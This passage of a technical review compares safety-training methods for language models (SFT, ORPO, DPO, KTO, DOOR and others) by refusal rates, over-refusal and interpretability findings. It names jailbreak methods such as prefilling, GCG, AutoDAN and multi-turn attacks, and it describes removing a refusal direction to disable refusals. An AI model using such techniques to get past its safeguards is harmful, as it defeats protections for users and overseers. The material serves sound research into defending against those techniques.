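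Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing this direction from a chat model's activations largely disabled its refusals, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions.

The team computed the direction at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts, then compared the trained models' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning model's direction. In Gemma's late layers, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

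The closeness of SFT and ORPO isn't surprising, because ORPO's loss contains the SFT loss and both methods used answers to BeaverTails prompts. The reasoning models may differ partly because of their format. The Gemma and Qwen reasoning models open their answers with a block of reasoning whether or not the request is harmful, so at the end of the prompt they are about to write reasoning rather than a refusal. But the Llama reasoning model refused some direct harmful requests without such a block, and its direction differed too, so format is probably not the whole explanation.

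Different directions can also produce similar behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

#### Attention heads and MLP layers

A refusal direction shows where harmful and harmless prompts look different to the model, but not which parts of the model cause it to refuse. Activation patching tests this by running the model on a harmful prompt and replacing the activation at one layer with the activation from a harmless prompt. The effect of layer $l$ is

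$$\Delta^{(l)}=\frac{L(\text{patched at } l)-L(\text{harmful})}{L(\text{harmless})-L(\text{harmful})}$$

where $L$ is the difference between the model's scores for its most probable refusal token and its most probable compliance token. A value of 1 means that swapping this one activation moved the model all the way from its response to the harmful prompt to its response to the harmless one. A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing.

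The team found the largest effects in late layers for every training method, then patched individual attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) in the five most important layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge. Parts with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it.

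In Llama, the most influential part after SFT was an attention head that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. The same head had an effect of −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO, and MLP layers mattered more in both cases. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread positive effects of 0.24 to 0.47 fairly evenly over many parts, while reasoning SFT produced an uneven structure dominated by MLP layers. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after all three kinds of training.

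Nguyen and colleagues argue that SFT left Llama and Gemma open to role play and similar attacks because refusal depended on attention heads, which are sensitive to particular words. That is plausible for Llama. In Gemma, though, they used patching and found an even spread after both SFT and ORPO, yet WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated throughout, but attack success still ranged from 18.8% to 36.6%. Whether heads or MLP layers dominate therefore doesn't explain why ORPO resisted jailbreaks better.

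The detailed rankings of Gemma's parts are also unreliable for SFT and ORPO. When the team redrew the sample of prompts, the new ranking correlated with the original at an average of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking for the reasoning model was much more stable, at 0.93.

### Three desirable properties

From these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested has all three properties they want from safety training:

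- Refusal should not depend too heavily on one type of component.
- Developers should be able to strengthen refusal without making the model less capable.
- Developers should be able to correct refusals with small, local edits.

The evidence for the last two comes mainly from steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations while the model runs. With moderately strong steering toward refusal, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell to 4% or less after every kind of training, while Gemma's barely changed. Steering cut attack success against Gemma's reasoning model from 36.0% to 17.2% on 250 sampled WildJailbreak prompts. Steering Gemma's ORPO model away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

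Steering a single attention head didn't work. It slightly increased over-refusal in the ORPO version of Gemma, and in one example it made the SFT version of Llama repeat the word "I" over and over.

Each of the nine trained models had some weakness, but these results don't show that fixing one weakness would cause another, so they don't establish a trade-off between the three properties. Llama lost capability under steering after every kind of training and Gemma kept it, so the second property seems to depend more on the model than on the training method. The team also counts ORPO's over-refusal as a failure of that property, although it defines the property by whether steering toward safety damages capability. The team's main complaint about reasoning SFT is the resources needed to generate the reasoning, which none of the three properties covers.

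### What the comparison with SFT leaves open

The behavioral results are more useful for deciding how to divide safety training between SFT and preference optimization, but they don't isolate the effect of preferences. The experiment compares SFT with ORPO, which is SFT plus a preference term weighted at only 0.1 in these runs, and it also changes the training data.

The training data favored ORPO on jailbreaks. The ORPO models trained on nearly three times as many safety examples as the SFT models and on no ordinary instructions, which could have made them more inclined to refuse anything suspicious. The lack of ordinary instructions may also have made them less capable. Without steering, Llama scored 28.5% on 200 MMLU questions after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT, where guessing would score 25%. Gemma scored 45.0% after ORPO and about 53% after SFT.

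ORPO refused fewer safe prompts than SFT in every model, even though the missing instructions should have put it at a disadvantage. That makes the result harder to dismiss, but the larger safety set could still explain some of it. In the Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues added 7,000 machine-translated safety examples to the original 3,000, and over-refusal after SFT fell from 40.5% to 24.5% with no change of method. The refusal counts also relied on phrase matching, which would have missed more of the ORPO models' refusals if those models had learned to decline in other words.

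Training an SFT model on only the chosen answers from ORPO's 11,179 pairs would have largely settled this, because any remaining difference from ORPO would come from the rejected answers and the preference term.

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, the source of the SFT and reasoning data, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that preferences do help. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the same kind of mix, 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety examples, and then applied DPO. The average attack success rate across plain and jailbroken forms of SORRY-Bench prompts fell from 9.2% after SFT to 1.0% after DPO. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. The model had already trained on ordinary instructions, so their absence can't explain the drop in attack success. However, the DPO stage added more safety data, and the main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

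Hu and colleagues also tried combining reasoning with preferences, which Nguyen and colleagues left for future work. Their version of DPO scores the reasoning and the final answer separately and puts more weight on whichever differs more in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, its attack success rate was 0.8%, close to the 1.0% for SFT followed by ordinary DPO. The difference was larger on the older Llama-2-7B, at 3.4% compared with 9.1%.

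#### A very small test of SFT and DPO

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) trained OPT-350M on one dataset, HH-RLHF, with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. In principle, this provides the comparison missing from the larger experiment, but SFT updated the whole model for two passes over the data, while DPO updated a small set of added weights for one pass.

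The safety test had 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape". A reward model rated 21 of the original model's answers harmless, compared with 24 after SFT, 18 after DPO and 22 after both. With only 50 prompts, differences of a few answers are very weak evidence of which method is safer. Pant describes the combined model as the best on every measure, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness.

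The gains in helpfulness were much larger. On 50 other prompts, the number of helpful answers rose from 11 to 28 after SFT, to 23 after DPO and to 33 after both. At this size, the experiment mainly shows a weak model learning to give usable answers.

### ORPO compared with DPO, PPO and KTO

Nguyen and colleagues used ORPO to represent preference methods that learn from a fixed dataset, so it matters how typical ORPO is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared ORPO with DPO, PPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

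All four started from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had been through SFT on general instructions but not on safety data. Each was then trained on preference data that mixed about 9,700 general examples with 10,800 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. To see whether safety carried over to unfamiliar prompts, the team tested the models on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety judgments agreed with human ones 98.4% of the time. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

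| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

ORPO was only slightly worse than PPO on prompts from the training source, but on DataAdvisor it gave harmful answers half the time, while PPO and DPO almost never did. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may be responsible. That would fit the weakness of plain SFT in the other experiment, but they didn't test this explanation. Unlike DPO, ORPO also has no frozen reference model, and its learning rate in these runs was eight times as high as DPO's.

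The team also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, with no further training. This barely helped on DataAdvisor, where 88.1% of the chosen answers were harmful. A reward model can select a refusal only if the SFT model generates one, whereas PPO used the same scores to change what the model generated.

The ranking is less clear on a second model, Qwen2, which the team trained with all of these methods except PPO. ORPO was again the worst of the preference methods, giving harmful answers to 47.6% of BeaverTails prompts. But DPO was nearly as bad at 42.4%, and KTO did much better than both at 16.9%. So the evidence that ORPO generalizes poorly is more consistent than the evidence that DPO generalizes well.

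#### Why ORPO looks strong in one study and weak in the other

Nguyen and colleagues found that ORPO resisted jailbreaks better than SFT on safety data, while Janiak and colleagues found that it was less safe than other preference methods. These results can both be true because they compare ORPO with different methods. Janiak and colleagues' SFT model had no safety training, so their study doesn't test whether ORPO beats safety SFT.

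The training data also differed, which could make ORPO look safer in the first study. That study applied ORPO to a base model using only safety pairs. The second study applied it to a model that already followed instructions, and almost half of the preference data was general. A model trained only on safety pairs may refuse more broadly, which would block more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests.

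The two studies' over-refusal figures aren't comparable, although they seem to support this, because the studies used different kinds of prompts. In the first, ORPO refused about a third of the safe XSTest prompts, which look dangerous. In the second, on LLaMA-7B, it refused about 1.5% of harmless instructions like those in its training data, which most models rarely refuse.

The two studies also used "out of distribution" to mean different things. The first trained its models on BeaverTails prompts and tested them on disguised requests. The second tested its models on harmful prompts from other datasets, without a deliberate jailbreak. The models also ranged from the original LLaMA-7B to Qwen3-8B, released years later, and the second study gave ORPO's preference term five times as much weight as the first did.

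*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested ORPO in a third setting, long fine-tuning on math problems, and found that it kept jailbreak success lowest. But those models could already refuse when that training began. ORPO's results are a poor guide to how well DPO or PPO would use the same data to teach refusal to models that don't already have it.

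## When preference training fails to produce refusals

DPO can make a model refuse less often even when it is used to increase refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to each harmful training prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other answers. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

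General chat preferences can also make a model comply more, but here the data was meant only to train refusal. The problem was that the models already refused so often that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model picked the better one. Most of the pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, rather than refusing over complying.

### How the loss improves while refusals become rarer

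Suppose that a model gives the chosen refusal a log-probability of −10 and the rejected answer −12. After some DPO training with $\beta=0.1$, the values are −14 and −24. The chosen answer has shifted by −4 and the rejected one by −12, so the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-4-(-12)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.371$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371, so training seems to be going well. But the refusal is now $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than before. If the refusal's log-probability had instead risen to −6 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −16, the loss would be the same, but the refusal would be 55 times more likely. Developers can tell these cases apart only by tracking the refusal's log-probability separately.

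Several earlier papers had reported this effect, which Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement. It is often harmless. For example, users will hardly notice if "I can't help with that" loses probability to "I won't help with that". Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports catastrophic displacement, in which probability moves from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning, in a very small experiment that trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

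A language model scores each possible next word by comparing an internal vector (a list of numbers) with a stored vector for that word, and better matches get higher scores. A DPO update moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the chosen word is "No", the rejected word is "Never", and each stored vector is a single number for how negative the word is, with 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so the update changes each word's score by −1 times its number. "Never" loses 3, "No" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 2. The update therefore raises the score of "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

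Something similar can happen when both responses in a preference pair are refusals. The two responses are alike mainly in that they refuse, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the training signal for refusing. The update then lowers the probability of the rejected refusal without doing much to raise that of the chosen one, and some of the lost probability goes to answers that comply.

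### Filtering out pairs of similar answers

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k}h_k^{w},\ \sum_{k}h_k^{l}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h_k^{w}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^{w}$ and $h_k^{l}$ are the model's internal vectors just before it writes token $k$ of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. It is zero when they are orthogonal, which fits Meta's finding that nearly orthogonal safety pairs worked well for Llama 3.

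The score predicted displacement on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring sets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

The team then filtered the refusal data using a length-corrected version of the score. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but with more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 3, prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also avoided displacement.

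Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either kind alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. A developer with reliable labels could therefore probably get much of the benefit without computing the score, by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

Researchers are still working on displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and similar methods. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reviews several proposed fixes, including DPO-Positive, which stops the chosen answer from losing probability.

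Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models with SFT on general instructions, then with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. The chosen answers lost a lot of probability in Gemma-2, the model for which the paper plots this. Yet across the eight models, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, though it also led to more over-refusal and lower-quality answers. The paper's own method, Suan, adds a penalty that keeps the probabilities of both answers close to their starting values. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that it came close to DPO on safety without those drawbacks.

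### Training the refusal and the harmful answer separately

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO can also stop training the refusal too early. Each DPO update pushes the probability of the refusal $y_w$ up and that of the harmful answer $y_l$ down, but the weight on both changes shrinks from 0.5 as the gap between the two log-probability shifts grows. In the example above, the weight has fallen to 0.31. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the paper, a gap of 10 reduces it to 0.007. The weight depends only on the gap, so if DPO has made the harmful answer very unlikely, the refusal gets almost no further training, even if it hasn't become more likely.

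Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives each answer its own loss term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is an SFT loss on the refusal, but the prompt also contains the opening tokens of the harmful answer, $y_{l,<k}$, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. The second term, negative preference optimization (NPO), lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The training also includes SFT on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer no longer reduces the weight on the refusal, which stays at 1.

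A second version, W-DOOR, puts more weight on the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens that a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, makes more likely than the reference model does.

The team tested both versions on Llama-3-8B against four kinds of attack. Prefilling begins the model's response with the start of a harmful answer. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that gets past refusals. Multi-turn attacks lead up to the harmful request over several messages. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

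| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

DPO did much worse than SFT against prefilling attacks but about as well against GCG and AutoDAN, so the evidence that it trains refusals poorly comes mainly from one attack. Zhao and colleagues also found that the DPO model was less likely than the original to produce refusal tokens after a harmful opening. Prefilling attacks still succeeded less often on the DPO model than on the original, presumably because harmful continuations had also become less likely.

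DOOR's refusal term is SFT, so comparing DOOR with SFT alone suggests what using harmful answers in training adds. It helped most against GCG, where attack success fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. Neither SFT nor DOOR did much against multi-turn attacks, which succeeded about half the time. A model trained with representation rerouting, which changes how a model represents harmful content, did better against multi-turn attacks (21.3% attack success) but worse against prefilling (33.8%).

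### Manacá-1B: correct rankings but no refusals

DPO can also fail to create refusals in the first place. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three failed attempts to use it on Manacá-1B, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. The first two were on an earlier version of the model:

- **Pairs from an existing dataset.** The model had written none of the answers. DPO over-optimized without making the model safer.
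- **Pairs based on the model's own answers.** Each pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer the model had actually given. After 153 training steps, the implied reward ranked almost every pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. Its answers didn't change on the training prompts either.
- **About 28,400 pairs from other projects.** The team tried these on the newer version and reports only that they weren't what made the model safer.

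The second attempt is the most informative because the team published its training figures, which rule out likelihood displacement as the cause. The average implied reward of the refusals rose by 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, that is an increase of 8.5 in log-probability, so a typical refusal became about 4,900 times more likely. The harmful answers became about six times less likely.

Together, the two shifts raised the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by a factor of about 30,000, but even a change that large may not be enough if refusals start out rare. If the refusal had started out a million times less likely than the harmful answer, the harmful answer would still be more than 30 times as likely. Menezes and colleagues similarly explain that the training figures compare two fixed answers, whereas in normal use the model has to generate its own first word, and its tendency to comply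 was too strong. They advise developers never to rely on these figures without checking what the model writes.

DPO might still have worked with longer training. The weight it put on a typical pair had fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.26, so refusals would probably have kept rising.

Safety SFT worked on both versions of the model. On the first, it raised the refusal rate on held-out harmful prompts from 0% to 75%, according to Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct* model card. On the second, the team started from a model that had been through SFT on 291,223 general examples and refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful prompts. It then trained on a much smaller safety mix:

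- 1,539 refusals, based on 465 harmful prompts
- 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, with extra copies of examples about helping someone in a crisis
- 1,700 general examples

The final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The team checked the six answers to harmful prompts not counted as refusals and found one real safety failure. The safest of four other Portuguese models refused 70.6% of the same harmful prompts and the same share of the harmless ones.

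### DPO as a cheap addition to an existing model

DPO worked much better in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025). The team started with four released chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, all of which had already been through SFT and DPO.

The team collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them with about 20 styles of jailbreak. It ran the training prompts through each model and kept those that produced an unsafe answer. Each pair used the model's own unsafe answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from an unrelated model as the chosen one. This yielded 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

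Attack success rates fell by 10% to 30% on topics and jailbreak styles that were not in the training data. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that the largest of these training runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones, excluding the cost of creating the data and testing the models.

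Model family mattered more than size. After training on 1,000 preference pairs, the 8B Llama model was safer than the 72B Qwen model. The Llama models were also more likely to become too cautious. After nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70B Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. After 50,000 examples, the 8B Llama model refused up to 35% of the full OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard subset. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples.

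The safety measurements depend on Llama Guard 3, which agreed with human labellers on 77.7% of answers after the team excluded those the labellers were unsure about. That leaves a substantial error rate, but the labellers agreed with each other about as often.

### SFT before KTO in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on SEA-Lion, a model based on Llama 3 8B. They wanted it to refuse toxic requests in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Half of the 25,000 training examples had harmful prompts, each with a refusal from GPT-4o and an unsafe answer from SEA-Lion. The other half had harmless prompts, each with one good answer. SFT and KTO could use both halves, but DPO could use only the harmful half because it needs both a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt.

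| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a toxic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 50.5 |
| SFT | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 | 7.4 |
| KTO | 76.5 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

KTO alone was unstable. Partway through training, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped, and the rewards on unsafe examples got worse. Lim and colleagues suspect that the jump made the model learn mostly from the good answers and too little from the bad ones. When they ran SFT first, the jump disappeared and KTO produced far more refusals. But SFT alone had already reached 98.5%, so KTO added little. The team also changed KTO's loss to make training smoother, but this barely changed the refusal rate.

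The toxicity figures, which seem to favor KTO alone, are hard to trust. After SFT, the model failed to refuse only 1.5% of harmful prompts, yet the classifier flagged 9.8% of its answers as toxic. The classifier must have flagged many refusals, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the prompt.

DPO's high rate of needless refusals probably comes from its data. When Lim and colleagues followed SFT with KTO on only the harmful half of the data, the model refused 30.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% when KTO used both halves.

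### How much a starting tendency to refuse explains

DPO gets its refusals from the dataset, so it can raise their probability even if the model has never written one. RL, in contrast, works only if the model already refuses sometimes. If DPO had the same requirement, that could explain these mixed results, since Manacá-1B never refused and the four released models often did.

The starting refusal rates don't fit the explanation well either. The table also includes two of the Arabic models that Zbib and colleagues trained with SFT and then DPO. Each study used its own test prompts, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

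| Model | Harmful prompts refused before DPO | Pairs | Refused after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Razin and colleagues) | 74.4% | Mostly two refusals | 33.4% |
| Manacá-1B, first version | 0% | Refusal over harmful answer | 0% |
| SEA-Lion | 9.3% | Refusal over unsafe answer | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 92.4% | Refusal over harmful answer; helpful answer over needless refusal | 89.5% |
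| Llama-3-8B, Arabic | 92.8% | Same as for Qwen | 96.2% |

SEA-Lion rarely refused at first, but DPO made it refuse most harmful prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa's base models also became much safer after DPO, even though they had no prior safety training. Razin and colleagues' Llama model refused often at first, but lost more than half of its refusals after DPO. A starting tendency to refuse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for DPO to work.

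The difference between the two answers in each pair better explains why Razin and colleagues' results differ from those of the retrofitting study. Both teams started with chat models that already refused many harmful requests. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals, while every pair in the retrofitting study contained a safe answer and an unsafe one. The studies also differed in their models and in who wrote the safe answers, but Razin and colleagues' filtering experiment supports the same explanation.

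Training on pairs of similar answers doesn't always weaken refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues added 7,000 Hausa pairs that, by their account, contrasted two safe answers of different quality. After DPO, the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts were exactly the same with or without these pairs. But even the untuned model refused every harmful prompt, so this was a weak test of whether such pairs can remove refusals.

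Manacá-1B's very low starting refusal rate probably mattered, because the rate had further to rise. The short training run may have mattered just as much. SEA-Lion started almost as low, but it was a larger model and trained on thousands of preference pairs.

The Arabic results are the hardest to explain. The models started with nearly the same refusal rate and trained on the same kinds of pairs, but DPO moved their rates in opposite directions. Two other models, ALLaM and a smaller Qwen, also refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO, by 4.2 and 6.7 percentage points. A small fall is unsurprising because half of the pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, but that doesn't explain why Llama refused more of both kinds of prompt.

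The source of the refusals may matter too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* says that DPO on human-written refusals made the model refuse too much and forget some of what it had learned, so the developers favored refusals written by their own SFT model. The SFT model had assigned the human-written refusals a very low probability. But in the Singlish and retrofitting studies, training with refusals from other models still improved safety, so the refusals don't always need to come from the model being trained.

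## Over-refusal: how each kind of training causes it and reduces it

Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse some harmless ones too. In the comparison of SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO on one set of base models, every trained copy refused more safe XSTest prompts than its base model, and plain SFT had the largest effect. Preference training can reverse some of this over-refusal, but it can also cause it.

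### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues measured how much refusal data SFT needs. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5, into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mix. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's answers much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, which include "Where can I shoot a photo?"

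The form of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking into a house, more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. This suggests that the models had partly learned to react to wording.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation for over-refusal. Suppose a training prompt asks for help to "create a fake testimonial video" with actors posing as real customers, and the example answer is a refusal. The SFT loss raises the probability of refusing given the whole prompt, without identifying which words made the request harmful. Harmless parts such as "create a video" and "can you help me" therefore become cues for refusal too. Xue and colleagues call these cues refusal triggers.

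To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt without the harmful intent. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model that other developers had modified to remove its refusals declined 3.6% of these prompts before training and 71.4% after SFT, even though harmless examples had 80% of the weight in the loss. After SFT, the rate was lower, at 45.4%, for paraphrases worded much less like the training prompts.

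Lu and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of gradients. Training the model to refuse prompt $x$ also changes how likely it is to refuse another prompt $x'$, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\propto K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the model's set of scores for the first token of its answer. $K$ is large when the weight changes that alter the answer to one prompt also alter the answer to the other. In small samples of prompts, $K$ between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high throughout safety SFT. SFT taught the model to refuse without teaching it to separate the two kinds of prompt. Partway through training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%.

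*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods do little to explain why models trained on correctly labelled data still reject harmless requests.

### Harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

An obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the SFT data, paired with helpful answers. Meta did this with borderline prompts for Llama 3. Lu and colleagues credit earlier work for this approach, including CoCoNot, a dataset Brahman and colleagues published in 2024.

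Xue and colleagues made their lookalikes from the harmful training prompts themselves. They used 248 examples based on the rewritten prompts as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They tried this with three methods:

- **SFT** on refusals and helpful answers.
- **Prefilled SFT**, in which each refusal follows a few words of compliance, much as in DOOR.
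- **RL**, with a rule that checks whether the model's answer is harmful.

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused on Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, and on the hard subset of OR-Bench. The last column is the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, measured with prefilling attacks for prefilled SFT.

| Model and method | Harmless training data | Koala | OR-Bench hard | SORRY-Bench ASR |
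|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | None | 5.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 57.2 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| | Matched | 21.1 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3, RL | Alpaca | 6.7 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| | Matched | 4.4 | 57.1 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2, untrained | None | 7.8 | 4.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Alpaca | 33.3 | 99.9 | 18.2 |
| | Matched | 12.2 | 55.3 | 25.1 |

The matched data reduced over-refusal under all three methods, but attacks succeeded more often, especially after RL. When Alpaca was the harmless data, the RL model answered nearly all the ordinary questions but refused almost every hard OR-Bench prompt, while the SFT model refused many of both.

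Matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones seems to have made the difference. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with their loosest paraphrases, the Llama 3 model refused 60.3% of Koala questions after SFT, about as many as with Alpaca.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the Alpaca models did surprisingly badly. After SFT with Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school math problems. Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca and refusals, but theirs kept answering ordinary instructions. Xue and colleagues say that their matched data reduced over-refusal to below its level before training, but after SFT the Llama 3 model refused more than it had before on all five harmless test sets.

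### A contrastive stage before safety SFT

To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues add a stage called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR) between pretraining and safety SFT. This stage uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts, and it doesn't need refusals or helpful answers to them.

During this stage, the loss compares the prompts' activations at a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen. Training pulls the activations for prompts of the same kind together and pushes those for harmful and harmless prompts apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate. This lowers $K$ between the two kinds of prompt, so refusals learned in the next stage, which is the usual safety SFT, spread less to harmless requests.

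Lu and colleagues compared DCR with safety SFT alone and with safety SFT that included the same XSTest prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Safety SFT | XSTest prompts added to SFT | DCR, then safety SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 31 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41 | 41 | 15 |

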